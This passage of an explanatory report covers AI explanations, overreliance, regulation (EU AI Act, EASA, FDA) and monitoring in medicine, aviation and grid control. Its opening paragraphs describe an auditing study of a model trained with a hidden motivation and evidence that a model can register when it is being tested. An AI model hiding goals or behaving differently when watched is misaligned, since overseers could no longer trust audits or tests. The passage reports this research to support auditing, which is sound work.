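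Researchers have also measured how much interpretability helps auditors. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, auditors that could read descriptions of the model's internal states found the motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Even the better-equipped auditors failed in at least 85% of attempts, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault.

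Internal analysis may also reveal when a test is unrealistic. On a set of programming problems, the descriptions of Claude's internal state indicated in 26% of cases that it had registered it was being tested, compared with under 1% of the real conversations Anthropic examined. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the internal state might only reflect an artificial-looking prompt. Either reading would matter to a buyer, because a model that can tell tests from real work may behave differently in each.

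For now, the evidence favours using these tools before deployment. But the two positions are less opposed than they seem, because auditors can tell operators about the faults they find. If developers can't completely stop an X-ray model from relying on scanner marks, they could perhaps train a probe to flag the affected images. The clinician would then see the warning "Less reliable on portable X-rays" and could order another test, without looking at a feature or a graph.

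## Approving the system and watching it in use

A warning such as "Less reliable on portable X-rays" covers only a fault that someone found before the system went into service. Regulators decide how much evidence is enough for approval, and staff in the hospital or control room then have to notice any faults the tests missed.

The main rules in Europe and the United States require that certain people be able to understand an AI system's output, but they rarely require evidence that this understanding improves decisions.

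### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places most duties on a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, in the European Commission's current text, these systems must come with instructions that state their accuracy, their limitations and any known circumstances that could make them less accurate. The instructions have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A system that doesn't explain its output can therefore comply, as long as the deployer can interpret the output and use it appropriately.

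Article 14 of the Commission's text requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware that people tend to over-rely on AI, particularly when it gives recommendations.

Awareness may not achieve much, since the pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover had been told that the AI ignored anything missing from its table. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that overreliance also depends on a system's design and the setting it's used in, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal with these causes adequately. Burden, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) also criticize the Act for underrepresenting end users. The deployer is usually a hospital or a grid company, and what its management understands from the instructions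 may never reach the person on shift.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) names medical devices among these products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could therefore use an older product for years without these protections.

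The Act also gives the person affected by a decision, but not the operator, a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, in the Commission's text, that person can ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act and excludes critical infrastructure, so it would not help someone who lost power after a bad switching decision. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and AlgoSoc explains that data protection law probably does.

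artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation, and the 2026 amendments left that date in place. However, the amendments postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how far anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### Grid advice that may escape the rules

An AI system for the electricity grid is high-risk only if it is a safety component. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines add that the organisation using it must have been designated as critical by its government. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another.

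The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* put much of the advice that grid operators receive outside the high-risk category. In one example, a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because the operator decides what to do and other safeguards exist. The Commission adds, correctly, that a false warning would not itself cause an outage, but it overlooks missed warnings. An operator who has come to rely on the system may stop looking for problems it hasn't flagged.

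In another example, the Commission considers AI high-risk if it detects unusual patterns in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or grid stability. But it lists AI that detects such patterns so that an operator can check them as not high-risk. A developer would struggle to tell which description fits a tool like GridOptions.

The July amendments don't settle whether an advisory tool is high-risk. They exclude systems used only for aspects of user assistance or optimisation that don't affect safety, but include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the final guidelines should appear by the end of 2026. Until then, a grid company would be wise to test an advisory tool as if it were high-risk, because operators can follow a bad recommendation whatever the tool's legal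 category. Article 14 specifically mentions recommendations as a cause of overreliance.

### Aviation and medicine

Aviation has its own safety law, so most of the AI Act does not apply to it directly. The aviation regulator EASA is working the Act's requirements into aviation rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026. The second will connect the specifications to existing aviation regulations, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

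For now, the most detailed official guidance on explanations is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper. It bases the need for an explanation on how much the AI changes the operator's job. Software that improves an existing display needs no new kind of explanation. EASA's examples include AI that analyses climb profiles in a controller's conflict-detection tool. An assistant that proposes a diversion airport does need a new kind of explanation, because the pilot has to judge the proposal.

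For such systems, EASA expects the applicant to define what the explanation contains, how detailed it is and when it appears, and to let the operator ask for more. Suggested contents include the AI's goal, the factors it considered and the sources of its data. These objectives concern the explanation itself, so an applicant could meet them without measuring how often pilots follow bad advice. EASA's 2026 conference paper comes closer to addressing this. It warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal situations.

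US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that clinicians don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasoned that clinicians making urgent decisions don't have time for such a review. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

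This exemption requires that clinicians be able to check the advice, but not that they actually do so. The experiments in earlier sections suggest that this difference matters, because many participants had the evidence in front of them and still followed the AI.

For AI that counts as a medical device, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance is more demanding. It covers usability evaluation and monitoring performance after approval. Emergo by UL's *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions* explains that manufacturers should test the human and the AI as a team. The maker of a sepsis warning system, for example, should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert. The guidance was still a draft when Emergo by UL answered questions about it in a webinar.

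| Rule or guidance | Who must understand what | Evidence about decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployers and overseers: the system's limits and how to interpret its output | No specific test of overreliance |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
| EASA's Issue 02 (guidance) | Pilots, controllers and engineers: enough to judge whether an action is appropriate | Explanation objectives don't set a limit on overreliance |
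| US exemption for decision support | Clinicians: the basis for a recommendation | None; they must be able to review it |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Intended users: what an output means and what triggered it | Tests with users |

A buyer who wants to know whether an explanation reduces mistakes will usually have to ask for more than the regulator does, starting with a test in which some of the AI's advice is bad.

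### Is validation a better safeguard?

Some researchers think regulators shouldn't require explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that existing methods can't reassure a clinician about an individual decision. Clinicians have to guess what the highlights on a heat map mean, and people tend to guess in the model's favour. The explanation is also an approximation with its own errors, so the clinician has to question it as well as the model's output.

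Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend rigorous validation, first on the developer's own data and then on data from patients elsewhere. Medicine already accepts drugs on this basis. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials had shown that it did. They still see a use for explanations in finding faults in a model. The evidence on audits supports this use better than the evidence on bedside use does.

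An example from the same year supports their case. Andrew Wong and colleagues took a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals were using and tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, well below the developer's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold the hospital used, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. A clinician looking at explanations for one patient at a time would have been unlikely to discover this.

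The main reply concerns responsibility. Julia Amann and colleagues argued in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) that clinicians need explanations to resolve disagreements with the AI, whether the clinician or the AI is wrong. Suppose validation shows that a model is right 95% of the time. A doctor who disagrees with it about one patient can't tell from that figure whether the model is wrong in this case. If the doctor has to answer for the decision, the model's overall accuracy is a weak defence for following it and doesn't help the doctor decide when not to follow it.

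This is a good argument for giving clinicians evidence they can check, but a much weaker one for heat maps or generated text. An unfaithful explanation can make a doctor feel able to justify a decision without giving them a real reason for it. The *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* describes a workshop held by the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, where participants said that clinicians need to be sure an AI's suggestion fits known medical practice. A plausible explanation would satisfy that need even when the suggestion was wrong for the patient.

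A second reply is that someone has to investigate errors. After a death or a near miss, validation results can show that such errors are rare but not why this one happened. But investigators don't need the operator's on-screen explanation to be complete. If the organisation has saved the inputs and the exact version of the model, specialists can rerun the case, change the inputs and use analysis tools that take hours.

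Validation and explanation therefore serve different purposes, and approval should require validation even when a system offers explanations. If the developer claims that an explanation makes the system safer, the explanation needs validating too, both on the model and with the people who will use it. Validation results can also go out of date. A model that passed at one hospital can fail after the hospital buys a new scanner, so studies of systems in service are very valuable.

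### What staff do when the AI doesn't give a reason

In November 2018, the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a system that uses a neural network to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. The system didn't explain individual scores. Specialist nurses monitored them and phoned the emergency doctors about high-risk patients. In *"The human body is a black box"* (2020), Mark Sendak and colleagues describe how the developers tried to earn trust in other ways, such as involving clinicians in the design, testing the system locally and collecting regular feedback.

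In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the system's introduction and found that the nurses did a great deal of work that nobody had planned. Before calling a doctor, a nurse would look through the patient's record to build a clinical picture that could support the warning. The nurses also learned how and when to approach busy doctors who had not asked for a computer's advice.

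In effect, the nurses were writing post-hoc explanations. These were not faithful, since the nurses couldn't know what the network had responded to, but the doctors could check them against the record. A nurse who found nothing to support a warning could also tell the doctor so, unlike GPT-4V in the dermatology experiment. But this work takes skilled staff time, which a hospital may not have counted when it bought the software.

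The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another sepsis tool, has had better results. It ran at five US hospitals, where Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. But they didn't assign patients at random, so clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest for patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise, or on days when the ward was calmer. Either could account for some of the difference.

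In a companion study by Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022), clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about a third of all alerts. They evidently didn't accept whatever the system flagged. But the figures don't measure overreliance, which would require knowing how many of the confirmed alerts were wrong.

Henry and other colleagues also interviewed 20 clinicians who used TREWS. Most had no deep understanding of machine learning. They had come to trust the system through experience, expert endorsement and knowing that someone had validated it. Air traffic controllers and flow planners told researchers something similar about trust in new tools.

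Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed three radiology departments at a large US hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). The departments used AI to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and to estimate children's bone age. In all three, the AI often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgement without giving a reason, which made the radiologists less certain.

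Only the lung cancer specialists regularly used the AI's results in their final decisions. When it disagreed with them, they went back to the image and tried to reconcile its answer with their own. The other two departments had no such routine, and the AI's results had little effect on their decisions. A hospital that judged success by log-ins would have counted all three deployments as successful. The study observed how the departments worked but didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show which one made the best decisions.

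Procter and Rouncefield found that UK air traffic controllers routinely check a tool's warnings against other tools and against their memory of its past mistakes. In all of these workplaces except two of the radiology departments, staff who couldn't see the AI's reasons looked for independent evidence instead. Managers should protect the time this takes. If they cut it to make the AI look more efficient, staff will have to choose between ignoring the AI and trusting it blindly.

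A more recent deployment built the second look into the software. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. A language model reviewed clinicians' notes as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red alert. Clinicians had to read red alerts before continuing, but they still made the decisions. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. The tool may also have improved the notes, which would make the care look better to reviewers than it was.

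### Recording overrides and finding shared mistakes

Regulators increasingly expect monitoring to continue after approval. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international group of medical device regulators, has separate stages for monitoring and for evaluating real-world performance. The EU legislation that postponed the high-risk duties also requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2027, but organisations already using AI need to plan their monitoring before then.

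Monitoring should start with overrides, the cases in which an operator rejects the AI's advice. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing them, and using patterns of disagreement to improve the system and its users' training. The software should save the inputs, the recommendation, the explanation as it appeared on the screen, and the model version. The operator should only have to choose a reason from a short list, such as "data out of date", "unsafe", "impractical" or "already solved another way", because having to write a paragraph each time would discourage overrides. A controller can choose the reason when traffic eases.

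Someone should then check which overrides were right. If 40 controllers reject the same kind of turn, the AI may have a fault, or the turn may be safe but unfamiliar to them. Managers shouldn't use the log to discipline individuals, because operators would soon learn to pick whichever reason is easiest to defend.

An override log contains no record of the most dangerous cases, in which the AI was wrong and the operator agreed. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong:

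| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator followed it | 910 | 18 | 928 |
| Operator overrode it | 60 | 12 | 72 |

Anyone reading the log would see 72 overrides, 12 of which caught a mistake by the system. They would not see the 18 mistakes that operators accepted, which amount to an overreliance rate of 60% (18 of 30 mistakes). A random check of 50 accepted recommendations would find only about one of the 18. Even if reviewers checked 150 and found no mistakes, the true rate of mistakes among accepted recommendations could still be about 2%.

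Reviewers will find more mistakes by searching where they are likely to surface. A hospital can start with patients whose discharge diagnosis differed from the one the AI and the doctor first agreed on. A grid company can compare the line loads a strategy was supposed to produce with the measured loads. An air traffic service can replay close calls in a simulator, and replay some uneventful traffic to see what the AI would have recommended with better data. A small random sample is still useful because it can reveal kinds of mistakes nobody thought to search for.

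Reviewers should preferably judge each case without knowing what the AI recommended. Otherwise the recommendation may lead them to make the same mistake as the operator.

### Retesting after an update

An update can change a model's explanations even if its recommendations and overall accuracy stay almost the same.

The organisation should keep a fixed set of past cases that the developer never uses for training. The set should include ordinary cases, known failures and some cases with missing or false data. After each update, the developer reruns them all and looks for recommendations that have become wrong, explanations that have changed while the recommendation stayed the same, and explanations that no longer pass the faithfulness tests they passed before. A change isn't necessarily a fault, but someone should be able to explain it before operators see it.

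Regulators are still working out how to supervise updates. One approach is for the developer to agree in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* treats these plans, together with monitoring after approval, as one of three critical and unresolved problems. Emergo by UL advises manufacturers to review periodically whether new or modified outputs call for further tests with users. A change in wording may need only an afternoon of testing with a few operators, but a switch from one recommendation to several options should go through the full comparison again.

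Operators also need to know what an update has changed. If it removes a weakness they have learned to watch for and introduces another, their experience will lead them to watch for the wrong one. A one-page note with two or three replayed cases would probably help them more than a list of technical changes.

### Checking that operators can still work without the AI

Using AI can also weaken the skill that operators need to catch its mistakes. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

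The doctors were experienced, and the drop of six percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But this was not a randomised trial. Doctors may have kept the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, or they may have been more tired in the second period because of the number of examinations. The result suggests that AI may erode skill but does not prove it. The AI in this study also marked things on a screen in real time, and it is not known whether a grid operator would lose the ability to find a switching action in the same way.

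To find out whether its operators get worse or better at working unaided, an organisation has to measure their unaided performance before it introduces the AI, because it can't recover that baseline later. It should then repeat the measurement every six months or so. Pilots and controllers already train in simulators, so their employers could add a few exercises with the AI switched off. Hospitals could set aside some cases for doctors to read first without AI, provided that a second reading with AI follows before anyone treats the patient.

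New staff need separate attention because a trainee who has always worked with the AI may never acquire a skill that an experienced operator may lose. The trainee's results won't show a decline, but comparing them with those of earlier trainees who had reached the same stage without the AI would reveal the gap.

The organisation should also decide beforehand what would make it restrict the AI or switch it off, such as a certain number of AI mistakes that operators accepted or a given fall in how well operators perform without it. Once people depend on a system, it becomes much easier to find reasons to keep it running.
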